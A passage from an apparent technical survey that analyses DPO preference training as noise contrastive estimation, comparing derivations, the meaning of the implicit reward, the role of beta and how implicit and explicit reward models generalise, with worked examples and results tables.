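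Estimating Z(x) from the set changes the weighting. In the example with K = 2 and α = 1, the weights in the exact loss add up to 3, 5 and 6 (each divided by 7/3) for the three pairs, whereas the soft labels in InfoNCA's practical loss always add up to 1. So the exact loss is true ranking NCE, while the practical loss weights the pairs as annotation does. Huayu Chen and colleagues prove that, with the exact loss, a model of unlimited capacity learns the right rewards up to a term that depends on the prompt. The practical loss has the same optimum in that case, but the two optima can differ for a model of limited capacity.

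They also state that the loss reaches zero at this optimum. This is true only if one response in each set has all the credit. Otherwise, the lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the labels, which averages 0.59 over the three pairs in the example.

The loss reduces to DPO when K is 2 and α goes to zero. For A and B, the soft label of B is 0.67 when α is 1, 0.80 when α is 0.5 and 0.999 when α is 0.1. In the limit, the response with the higher reward has a soft label of 1 and the other has 0, so the only term left in the sum is the DPO loss, −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

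The algebra is correct, but the limit describes labels without noise, in which B beats A every time. DPO's own derivation assumes Bradley–Terry labels, and these correspond to a different value of α. A labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), so the average DPO loss for the pair over repeated labelling is

−σ(r₁ − r₂) · log σ(r̂₁ − r̂₂) − σ(r₂ − r₁) · log σ(r̂₂ − r̂₁)

This is the InfoNCA loss with K = 2 and α = 1, because σ(r₁ − r₂) is the soft label of y₁ at that temperature. Random hard labels therefore give the same loss on average as soft labels.

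A single label has one winner and one loser in either case, so the difference appears only when many people label the same pair. If 300 labellers compare A with B under the Bradley–Terry model, about 200 choose B and 100 choose A, and the best gap between the implicit rewards is log 2. Without noise, all 300 choose B, and no finite gap is best because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. It is 0.41 for a gap of log 2, 0.13 for a gap of 2 and 0.007 for a gap of 5. When developers pair the best-scored response with the worst, as for Apertus 1.5, the pairs are probably closer to this noiseless case.

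Huayu Chen and colleagues tested InfoNCA by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions, each with four responses that GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10. The table compares InfoNCA with three ways of turning the ratings into pairs for DPO. MT-bench is a conversation test that GPT-4 scores out of ten, and the last column gives the results of a human comparison.

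| Training | MT-bench | Win rate against DPO with one pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best response with one random other | 7.34 | 50.0% |
| DPO, best response with each of the others | 7.22 | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA, all four responses | 7.63 | 56.9% |

InfoNCA had the highest MT-bench score, but people liked DPO with three pairs per prompt about as much. The soft labels may also contribute little to the benefit. The default temperature α was 0.01, and the published pseudocode divides the ratings by α directly, so a difference of 0.1 in rating gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to the best response unless there is a tie. The extra responses are a more likely cause, since raising the number of responses per prompt, K, from 2 to 4 lifted InfoNCA's MT-bench score from 7.38 to 7.63.

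Later methods use the same K-way comparison but take the noise from the policy that wrote the candidates. *ReNCE* (2026), which trains models to reason, replaces the frozen reference model in the implicit reward with the previous version of the policy. Several candidates may count as positive, and each is the right answer in its own classification task. The partition function again cancels. *GeMPO* (2026) applies a similar loss to diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point.

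### One rejected response as an estimate of the partition function

Zhuotong Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 paper treats rejected responses as samples for approximating a likelihood gradient, reach DPO through maximum likelihood. They define a model

p_θ(y | x) = μ(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)) / Z_θ(x)

where μ is a proposal distribution, meaning one that we can sample from. They assume that the chosen response comes from the optimal policy π⋆ and the rejected ones from μ. Leaving out a term that does not depend on θ, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response is −r̂(x, y_w) + log Z_θ(x).

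The partition function Z_θ(x) is the average of exp(r̂) over μ. They estimate it by averaging exp(r̂) over the chosen response and M rejected ones. With M = 1, the loss becomes

−r̂(x, y_w) + log { [exp(r̂(x, y_w)) + exp(r̂(x, y_l))] / 2 } = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)) − log 2

which is the DPO loss minus a constant. On this view, the rejected response is there to help estimate the partition function. A better estimate should then improve training, and this idea led them to MC-PO, a method for choosing harder rejected responses.

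However, the average is an odd estimate of the partition function because it includes the chosen response, which did not come from μ. In the A, B, C example, with the true rewards and with the reference model as μ, the estimate averages 8/3, but the correct value is 7/3. We can't leave the chosen response out, because the estimate of log Z_θ(x) would then be r̂(x, y_l) and the loss would be r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w), which falls without limit as r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) grows.

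The chosen response belongs in the average because it is one of the two candidates in the classification task, a reason that maximum likelihood alone does not provide. Zhuotong Chen and colleagues use this task in their proof. The task also has a guarantee of consistency with a single noise item, which a one-sample estimate of the likelihood lacks.

The model p_θ also generally differs from the policy. Substituting the definition of r̂ shows that p_θ is proportional to μ · (π_θ / π_ref)^β, which equals the policy only if μ is the reference model and β is 1. In that case, Z_θ(x) is the sum of the policy's own probabilities, which is always 1, so it doesn't need to be estimated. The exact negative log-likelihood is then −log π_θ(y_w | x) plus a constant, and minimising it is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. For other values of β, Z_θ(x) is intractable, but maximum likelihood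 fits a distribution other than the policy.

### Imitating the chosen responses

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's behaviour from examples. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, treat the chosen responses as the expert's examples and call their distribution π_chosen. They fit a tilted reference model to it, with a trainable reward r_φ, by minimising the average of

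−r_φ(x, y_w) + log Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r_φ(x, y))

To make the sum tractable, they replace the reference model with a distribution that puts probability 1/2 on each of y_w and y_l. The sum shrinks to [exp(r_φ(x, y_w)) + exp(r_φ(x, y_l))] / 2, and the whole expression becomes −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)), again up to a constant. This is the loss for training a reward model in RLHF. In this view, the second stage of RLHF is distillation. They train a policy to match the tilted model, with β as the temperature, so that the policy can generate text directly.

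This derivation depends on the two-point distribution, which is hard to defend as a reference model. A reference model assigns probabilities to all possible responses before the pair is seen, but the two-point distribution already contains the chosen response and changes from one training item to the next, even when the prompt stays the same. Xiao and colleagues also use it only inside the sum, and π_ref is the real language model again in the distillation step. The algebra is the same as in the likelihood derivation, where an average over the chosen and rejected responses replaced the partition function, and it likewise needs the classification task to justify it.

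Xiao and colleagues give a separate argument for DPO itself that avoids the two-point distribution. They assume that chosen responses come from π_chosen and rejected ones from π_ref, and train a scoring function f with InfoNCE. At the optimum, f/β equals log(π_chosen(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If this log density ratio is the reward and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, the optimal policy is π_chosen. They can therefore write the ratio in terms of the trainable policy, which gives the DPO loss. The argument requires only two known sources of responses and does not assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

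This derivation gives the DPO loss only for β = 1. The quantity inside the InfoNCE loss is f/β, and this whole quantity equals the log density ratio, so substituting the policy gives −log σ applied to a plain difference of log ratios. The β in the paper's final formula does not follow from the earlier steps. The assumption about where the responses come from also fits poorly with the paper's description of preference data, in which both responses typically come from the reference model and a labeller then picks one, so the losers are no longer ordinary samples from that model. The paper also derives its own loss, DIL, from the same density-ratio view.

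### Derivations from mutual information

InfoNCE also gives a lower bound on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and two papers approach DPO from this side. In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) aim to maximise the mutual information between the policy and a model that writes the chosen responses. The bound contains an average over an equal mixture of chosen and rejected responses. With one of each, the bound reduces to log σ(T_w − T_l), where T is a trainable scoring function. This is the form of the reward-model loss. To reach DPO, they set T to the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to that of the model that writes the chosen responses. But the DPO loss has the reference model in the denominator and a factor of β in front of the log, and neither follows from this choice of T.

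*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses the response and its label, preferred or dispreferred, as the variables. Using the implicit reward as the scoring function again gives the DPO loss, but here the negative examples don't meet the requirements of the InfoNCE bound. The bound requires negatives in which the label is independent of the response, as it would be if the labels were shuffled. The negative in the DPO loss is a rejected response with its correct label, so the label depends on the response.

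## What the learned reward measures

At the optimum of the classification task behind the DPO loss, the implicit reward is a log density ratio plus a constant for each prompt:

r̂(x, y) = log(t(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x)

where t is the reward-tilted distribution. The reward therefore measures how strongly a response points to one source rather than the other.

In the example with responses A, B and C, dividing t's probabilities (1/7, 2/7 and 4/7) by the reference model's 1/3 gives density ratios of 3/7, 6/7 and 12/7. Suppose a response is equally likely to come from t or the reference model. If it is C, the odds are 12 to 7 that it came from t. If it is A, the odds are 7 to 3 that it came from the reference model. B is weak evidence for the reference model, even though it beats A in two comparisons out of three.

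For text, the evidence adds up token by token. A token that has the same probability under both models adds nothing to the reward, whether that probability is 90% or 1%, so the reward does not measure how natural or probable a response is. It reflects quality only through the choice of the two distributions. For the Olmo 3 Think pairs, the ideal reward compares the probabilities that Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B give to a response. It rises with sound reasoning if the larger model reasons soundly more often, but it also rises with any phrase that is more probable under the larger model than under the smaller one.

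### A constant for every prompt

The ranking loss leaves c(x) free, but a policy's probabilities must sum to one for every prompt. As Rafailov and colleagues show, this requirement singles out one member of each family of equivalent rewards:

r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses to the prompt x, so it is large when the reference model already answers the prompt well. The implicit reward therefore measures how good a response is relative to the reference model's own responses.

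Suppose a second prompt also has responses A, B and C with the same rewards as before, but the reference model gives C a probability of 80%, and A and B 10% each. With β at 1, Z is 7/3 for the first prompt and 7/2 for the second. The implicit reward of C is log(12/7), or 0.54, on the first prompt and log(8/7), or 0.13, on the second, although its true reward is log 4 on both.

Adding β log Z(x) back would not make the scores comparable across prompts, even if we could compute it. If we add some amount f(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt, β log Z(x) also grows by f(x), and r̂ stays the same. Pairs of responses to the same prompt contain no information about whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

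Many uses of the implicit reward avoid the problem. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes a way to choose training pairs by the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, and the constant cancels from that difference. Keeping every response with a reward above some threshold would be less safe, because it would favour prompts that the reference model answers badly.

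Comparing responses across prompts requires a further assumption. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts a chosen response to one prompt with rejected responses to others, so the partition functions Z no longer cancel. The paper assumes that Z is nearly the same for similar prompts and uses weights to limit the effect of any remaining difference. The assumption is plausible for two wordings of the same question, but harder to defend for an easy and a hard question on the same topic, since the reference model may do much better on the easy one.

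### The annotator's preference distribution

Another account of the reward starts from the person who labels the pairs. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p⋆ over outcomes and chooses between two of them by the Luce choice rule, a standard model of human decisions:

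P(y₁ beats y₂) = p⋆(y₁) / [p⋆(y₁) + p⋆(y₂)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with p⋆ in place of exp(r). Fitting a reward r with the usual loss amounts to minimising the average KL divergence between the annotator's true choice probabilities and the predicted ones. The paper's first theorem states that, if every possible pair has a positive probability of being drawn, this average reaches its global minimum when exp(r(y)) is proportional to p⋆(y) for every outcome y.

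As in Ma and Collins's proof for ranking NCE, the loss reaches its minimum only when every predicted probability is exactly right. A reward equal to log p⋆ plus a constant achieves this, and no other reward does, because the data cover every pair.

Dumoulin and colleagues illustrated the theorem with outcomes that were single numbers between −10 and 10. The simulated annotator's distribution had 40% of its probability in a narrow bell curve around −2.5 and 60% in one four times as wide around 2.5. They drew 32,768 pairs uniformly at random, picked each winner by the Luce rule and trained a small network on the results. The network's output, once exponentiated and normalised, closely matched the annotator's two-peaked distribution. The setting is favourable because random pairs cover a short line densely, which no dataset could do for the space of possible texts.

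The annotator's distribution p⋆ generally differs from the tilted distribution t, which is proportional to π_ref · p⋆ when β is 1. They are equal in the three-response example only because its reference model is uniform. The second reference model assigns C a probability of 80%, which raises C's probability under t to 91%, while C's probability under p⋆ is still 57%.

Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if the annotator follows the Luce rule, DPO's optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · p⋆^(1/β) for any β. They checked this by fine-tuning a one-dimensional model with β set to 1, 4 and 16, and the trained distributions matched the formula. If the annotator's choices instead depend on how much better an outcome is than the base model would lead us to expect, following DPO's own formula with p⋆ as the policy, DPO recovers p⋆ itself. The same recorded choices fit both assumptions, so we can't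 tell from the data alone which distribution the policy has learned.

For text, a density ratio seems a more plausible basis for people's choices than probability alone. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities as the p⋆ of a simulated annotator. Under the Luce rule, this annotator preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 about 97% of the time, although the model would almost never write such short sentences. This happens because each extra token lowers a sentence's probability, so the Luce rule favours shorter sentences. A density ratio largely avoids this bias because extra tokens also lower the reference model's probability. The theorem also assumes that all the choices come from one distribution, which may not be true for a group of annotators with conflicting tastes.

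### What β changes

If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the preference pairs determine the differences between implicit rewards, regardless of β. The policy does depend on β, since it is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β).

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability of A | 1/7 | 1/21 | about one in a million |
| Policy's probability of B | 2/7 | 4/21 | 0.1% |
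| Policy's probability of C | 4/7 | 16/21 | 99.9% |
| Implicit reward of A | −0.85 | −0.97 | −1.28 |
| Implicit reward of B | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Implicit reward of C | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

In every column, the implicit rewards of neighbouring responses differ by log 2, or about 0.69, so only the additive constant changes between columns. The policy equals the tilted distribution t when β is 1 and is a sharpened version of t when β is smaller.

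An experiment with real preference data shows a similar pattern. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using five values of β. On held-out pairs, they measured how often the chosen response had the higher implicit reward and how often it had the higher probability under the policy. They also ran AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares a model's responses with GPT-4's own, and corrected the win rate for length. These are the results for the Mistral model.

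| β | Implicit reward ranks correctly | Policy's probability ranks correctly | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.57% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36% |

Over a twentyfold range of β, the accuracy of the implicit reward changed by about 5 points and that of the policy's probability by 21. Similarly, for the other model, Tulu 2, the reward's accuracy stayed between 75% and 78%, while the policy's rose from 46% to 68%. We should expect this if β doesn't affect the reward differences and only changes how far the policy moves from the reference model. When β is large, the policy's ranking is mostly the same as the reference model's, and dividing by π_ref removes the reference model's contribution.

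Dividing by π_ref matters when people score responses without a reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a fallback for when the reference model is unavailable, which sets π_ref to 1 so that the score depends only on the policy's probability. Unlike the partition function, the missing term differs between two responses to the same prompt, so it does not cancel when their scores are compared. For the Mistral model with β at 0.1, the fallback would reduce accuracy from 72% to roughly chance.

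The win rates peaked at a β of 0.01 for the Mistral model and 0.02 for Tulu 2, whose output degenerated at 0.005. These settings are far from 1, the value at which DPO would estimate the tilted distribution. Developers usually want a model that gives the best responses most of the time, not one that reproduces t, mediocre responses included, and a small β serves that purpose. So noise contrastive estimation is a better description of the reward DPO learns than of the policy developers use.

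### Two errors with the temperature

The distinction between the reward and the policy is easy to lose in a derivation. Huayu Chen and colleagues prove that the optimal score in InfoNCA, their K-way version of DPO, is r/α + C(x), and that the resulting policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/α). For this proof, they define the policy as π_ref times the exponential of the score, suitably normalised. In the loss that they actually use, the score is β log(π_θ / π_ref), so the policy is proportional to π_ref times the exponential of the score divided by β. At the optimum this gives

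π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / (αβ))

The theorem and the loss agree only when β is 1. Otherwise, the effective temperature is αβ. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the theorem gives C a probability of 4/7 in our example, but the loss leads to 99.9%. Using α/β in the soft labels gives a temperature of α. The error does not affect the measured results, since α and β are tuned anyway, but α alone does not determine how strongly InfoNCA tilts the reference model.

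A different error arises if we treat the chosen responses as samples from the optimal policy of RLHF, as Zhuotong Chen and colleagues do in their likelihood derivation. That policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so if the rejected responses come from the reference model, the classifier learns a log density ratio of r/β instead of r. The loss sets β log(π_θ / π_ref) equal to this ratio, which divides the reward by β a second time and makes the trained policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β²). In our example with β at 0.5, C would make up 76% of the chosen responses but 94% of the trained policy's responses. With β at 0.1, the odds of C against B would be 2^100 instead of 2^10.

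Ordinary preference labels do not cause this problem, because the choices that people or models make between responses do not depend on β. Those choices reflect r, and DPO divides r by β once. The double division would occur if developers took the chosen responses from a model they had already tuned with a given β, took the rejected ones from its reference model, and then ran DPO with the same β.

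### Ranking new responses

If the implicit reward is a good estimate of a log density ratio, it should be able to rank responses outside the training data. Some developers rely on this in iterative DPO, where they use the implicit reward to label new responses for the next round of training. The alternative is to label them with an explicit reward model of the kind used in RLHF.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two kinds of reward. They trained both on the same pairs, using three starting models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and three datasets (Anthropic's human comparisons, conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, and UltraFeedback). They then measured how often each reward ranked the chosen response higher, on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. The accuracies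 below are averages over the nine combinations of model and training dataset.

| | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward (DPO) | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Explicit reward model | 76.6% | 66.3% |

The explicit model averaged higher on the other datasets in all nine combinations. The largest gap was about 5 points, for Mistral-7B trained on Anthropic's data. In tests with Gemma-2B, Lin and colleagues found the same weakness when they changed only the prompts or only the source of the responses.

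Noise contrastive estimation predicts the loss of accuracy in this result, but not the gap between the two rewards. Its guarantee covers only responses that appear often enough in both the data and the noise, so we should expect any learned ratio to be less accurate on other responses, and both rewards did lose at least 10 points. Both minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same pairs, so in theory they share an optimum. The gap must come from how each model generalises from a limited set of pairs to new text.

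A gap of 3 points can matter in training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma-2B. In each round, the model wrote eight responses to every prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest rewards formed a new pair. On AlpacaEval, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% after the initial DPO training to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

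*RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark of how well reward models adapt to diverse preferences, supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The implicit reward of Tulu 3, a DPO-trained model with 8 billion parameters, ranked 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model of the same size and also based on Llama 3.1, ranked 68% correctly. But the two models were trained on different data, so the way they compute the reward may not account for the whole difference.

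### Verifying without generating

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the gap is not explained by the same model having to write responses as well as score them. The proposed explanation was that this makes the task harder, because writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one.

Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can be at least δ higher for every correct response than for every incorrect one, even if the total probability of the correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β) over the reference model. If that probability starts at one in a trillion, and δ and β are both 1, it need only reach about three in a trillion. The implicit reward can then separate correct from incorrect responses perfectly while the policy almost never produces a correct one.

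Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on pairs in which the chosen response was a valid cycle and the rejected one was not. On new networks, the implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. The same policy never produced a valid cycle when asked to write one.

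The density-ratio reading predicts this result. A classifier relies on the ratio of two probabilities, which can be accurate even when both probabilities are tiny. A high implicit reward therefore does not mean that the policy is likely to write the response.

### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how training on one response changes the reward of another. For an explicit reward model with fixed internal representations, training raises the reward of a new response if its representation is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. These representations largely capture meaning, so the reward of a paraphrase of a good response also rises.

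The implicit reward depends on individual tokens as well. For each pair of tokens, one from the new response and one from the chosen response, the effect of a training step includes a coefficient

ρ = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − p₁ − p₂ + s

where p₁ is the probability of the new token in the chosen token's context, p₂ is the reverse, and s measures the overlap between the model's predictions in the two contexts. Suppose that "yes" and "sure" are the only likely words in both contexts and each has a probability of 0.5. Then p₁, p₂ and s are all 0.5. When the chosen response contains "yes", the coefficient is +0.5 for a new response with "yes" and −0.5 for one with "sure". If the contexts have similar representations, the training step raises the reward of "yes" and lowers that of "sure", even though the two mean the same. The probabilities of the next token must sum to one,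 so one synonym gains at the expense of the other.

In a simplified setting with fixed representations and single-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can't rank tokens that were absent from training. Each training step changes only the scores of the two tokens in the pair, so the difference in implicit reward between any two other tokens stays at zero. An explicit reward model can still rank them if its representations are good enough.

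They then ran a controlled test of paraphrasing with four small models. They asked the models whether they agreed with various statements, and wrote four responses that expressed agreement (chosen) and four that expressed disagreement (rejected). Both kinds of reward learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit rewards were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, so their ranking was almost completely reversed.

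The test is extreme because the training data contained only eight different responses. In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. They tested the models on new pairs of the same kind, pairs with different wording, and pairs from different subject areas. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 changed the wording by paraphrasing the responses or translating them into French or Spanish.

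| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did badly with new wording, as the analysis predicts, but it scored 10 points higher than the explicit model when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics and code. That advantage may not be reliable. Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models. The explicit model scored 83% and the implicit reward 72%. When the training data was Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored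 74% and the explicit model 62%.

The two papers also disagree about familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found no gap on average. They tuned the training settings separately for each kind of reward and trained the implicit reward for twice as many epochs, which may have helped it.

Razin and colleagues also trained implicit rewards without the reference model, and the gap remained, so the noise density in the formula is not the cause. Noise contrastive estimation treats the score as a flexible function and does not specify how a network generalises from a finite sample. The weakness with new wording comes from building that function out of next-token probabilities, a choice the classification argument does not address.

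### Generating text with the ratio

The log ratio can also guide the writing of new text. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) introduces a method, ConG, that uses a small DPO-trained model to improve a larger one. At each step, it scores every candidate token v by

(1 − α) · log(π_tuned(v) / π_ref(v)) + α · log π_tuned(v)

where π_tuned and π_ref are the small model after and before DPO, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. The first term is the token's share of the implicit reward, without the factor β. Here α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to InfoNCA's temperature. At α = 1, the rule reduces to ordinary decoding from the tuned model. The method excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely token. This is a sensible precaution, since a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large by accident.

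The researchers used 3-billion-parameter models to produce responses in this way and fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on them. The full method adds a DPO stage, which pairs each of these responses with one generated by the larger model. The table gives average scores over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts.

| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
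|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the tuned small model's ordinary responses | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Fine-tuning on responses written with the log ratio | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The second and third rows use the same small model as the teacher, so the gain of about 10 points comes mainly from how that model generated the responses. GPT-5 gave lower scores as a judge but ranked the methods in the same order. The ratio seems more useful here than in the ranking tests. One likely reason is that it compares tokens that are plausible under the small model, so it stays close to the text used in that model's DPO training.

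The paper's proof that this decoding raises the implicit reward contains an error. The proof uses π_tuned multiplied by (π_tuned / π_ref)^(1−α) as the token distribution, but exponentiating the score above gives π_tuned / π_ref^(1−α). Sampling from this second distribution can lower the expected reward. Suppose there are two tokens, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 under π_ref and 4/5 and 1/5 under π_tuned. Sampling from π_tuned picks the first token, which has the higher reward, 80% of the time, but sampling with α = 0 picks it only 67% of the time.

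The experiments avoid this problem because they always choose the token with the highest score. Given the same preceding text, lowering α then never selects a token with a smaller log ratio. In the paper's measurements, the implicit reward of whole responses rose steadily as α fell. The score from a separate reward model was high for α up to 0.5 and dropped sharply above that.

Other methods apply the small models' ratio to a larger model as it generates text. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) lists several, including proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning, which add the difference between the small models' token scores to the larger model's scores. This resembles tilting the larger model by the small model's implicit reward, except that the method normalises the probabilities at every token. Each of these partition functions depends on the text so far, so they differ between responses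 and don't cancel as Z(x) does in the DPO loss.

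## Where preference pairs differ from data and noise

The DPO loss is exactly a ranking NCE loss when the two responses are sampled independently, the chosen one from the reward-tilted distribution and the rejected one from the reference model. Almost no preference dataset meets these conditions. Labellers usually choose between two responses from the same source, or from models unrelated to the reference model. They label most pairs only once, and they disagree with each other. Training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

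### Winners are not draws from the tilted distribution

Suppose we draw both responses independently from the reference model, and a labeller picks the winner with the Bradley–Terry probability. If the two responses are identical, that response counts as both winner and loser. The winners then follow the distribution

w(y | x) = 2 π_ref(y | x) · p̄(x, y)

where p̄(x, y) is the average probability that y beats a response from the reference model, with an identical response counting as one half. The losers follow 2 π_ref(y | x) · (1 − p̄(x, y)). In the three-response example, with exponentiated rewards of 1, 2 and 4, this gives the following probabilities.

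| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Winners | 0.230 | 0.333 | 0.437 |
| Losers | 0.437 | 0.333 | 0.230 |
| Tilted distribution t | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |

C is much less common among the winners than under the tilted distribution t, and the losers are not samples from the reference model. Raising C's reward would not make C as common among the winners as it is under t. Since p̄ is at most 1, a response can be at most twice as common among the winners as in the reference model's output. As C's reward grows without limit, its probability under t approaches 1, but its share of the winners approaches only 56%.

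If DPO learned the density ratio of winners to losers, it would therefore learn the wrong reward. A classifier that saw winners and losers drawn separately would put the odds of C against A at (0.437 / 0.230)², or 3.6, and one that compared winners with fresh reference responses would put them at 1.9. The correct value is 4. DPO finds it because it keeps each winner with the loser it actually beat. The probability of a labelled pair is a product of two factors:

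P(y₁, y₂, and y₁ wins | x) = P(y₁, y₂ | x) · σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The first factor doesn't involve the policy and only determines how often each pair appears. The DPO loss fits the second factor, which is the probability of the label given the pair. C beats A in four out of five comparisons, regardless of how common either is among the winners.

With this reply, the Bradley–Terry model is again an assumption about people, as in the standard derivation. The derivations from maximum likelihood and imitation learning treat the chosen responses as samples from the distribution that the policy should learn, but here we can't. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone would give C a probability of 44%, compared with 57% under t.

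If the data and the noise in NCE have the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the policy does not change. In DPO, a labeller still has preferences even when the reference model matches them. Suppose that the reference model produces responses A, B and C in the proportions 1 : 2 : 4, and that these are also the labeller's preference weights. The labeller still prefers C to A four times out of five, so DPO with β = 1 multiplies the proportions by the weights, giving 1 : 4 : 16. C's share rises from 57% to 76%.

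Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general version of this. Under mild assumptions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO can both improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor and leave it unchanged on prompts where the reference model already matches people's preferences. They propose a loss, TYPO, that moves the reference model out of the classifier and into a separate penalty. Whether DPO's behaviour is a fault depends on the goal, since a developer who wants the best response as often as possible will welcome the extra sharpening.

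### Responses from other models

NCE requires a known noise distribution, and an error in that distribution carries over to the estimate. Yet developers often run DPO on responses that the reference model did not generate, such as those in the Apertus pairs, which came from 24 models. How this mismatch affects the optimal policy depends on where the labels came from.

If someone judged the responses, the first theorem of Dumoulin and colleagues holds wherever the responses came from, as long as the pairs cover every response. With unlimited data, a flexible enough policy therefore still becomes the reference model tilted by the right reward. Here π_ref is the model we chose to tilt, and it does not have to describe the noise.

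If the label only records which model wrote which response, as for Olmo 3 Think, the source determines the reward. With β at 1, the policy becomes proportional to π_ref · π₊ / π₋, where π₊ is the strong model and π₋ the weak one. The policy equals π₊ only if the weak model is also the reference model. Suppose the strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the weak model has the reverse probabilities, and the reference model is uniform. The trained policy then gives C a probability of 76%, compared with the strong model's 57%. This may be an advantage for delta learning, since the developers wanted to move their model in the direction from weak to strong rather than copy the strong model.

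In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reach a less reassuring conclusion about a wrong reference model. They assume that one model generated all the responses and that the π_ref in the loss is an imperfect copy of it. The reference error measures how far the ratio of the two models' probabilities is from 1. For three methods, they bound how much less reward the learned policy earns than the best policy when the Bradley–Terry model holds. In the table, n is the number of pairs, v measures the complexity of the policy class, c is a positive constant, and the bounds omit constant factors.

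| Method | Bound on the lost reward |
|---|---|
| PPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + reward error |
| DPO | exp(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + reference error |
| DRPO, their own method | β + √(v/n) + v/n + reward error × reference error |

With enough data and a suitable β, only the error terms remain. Xu and colleagues add that DPO's term is tight, meaning that if the reference error stays constant, the loss of reward does too, however large the dataset.

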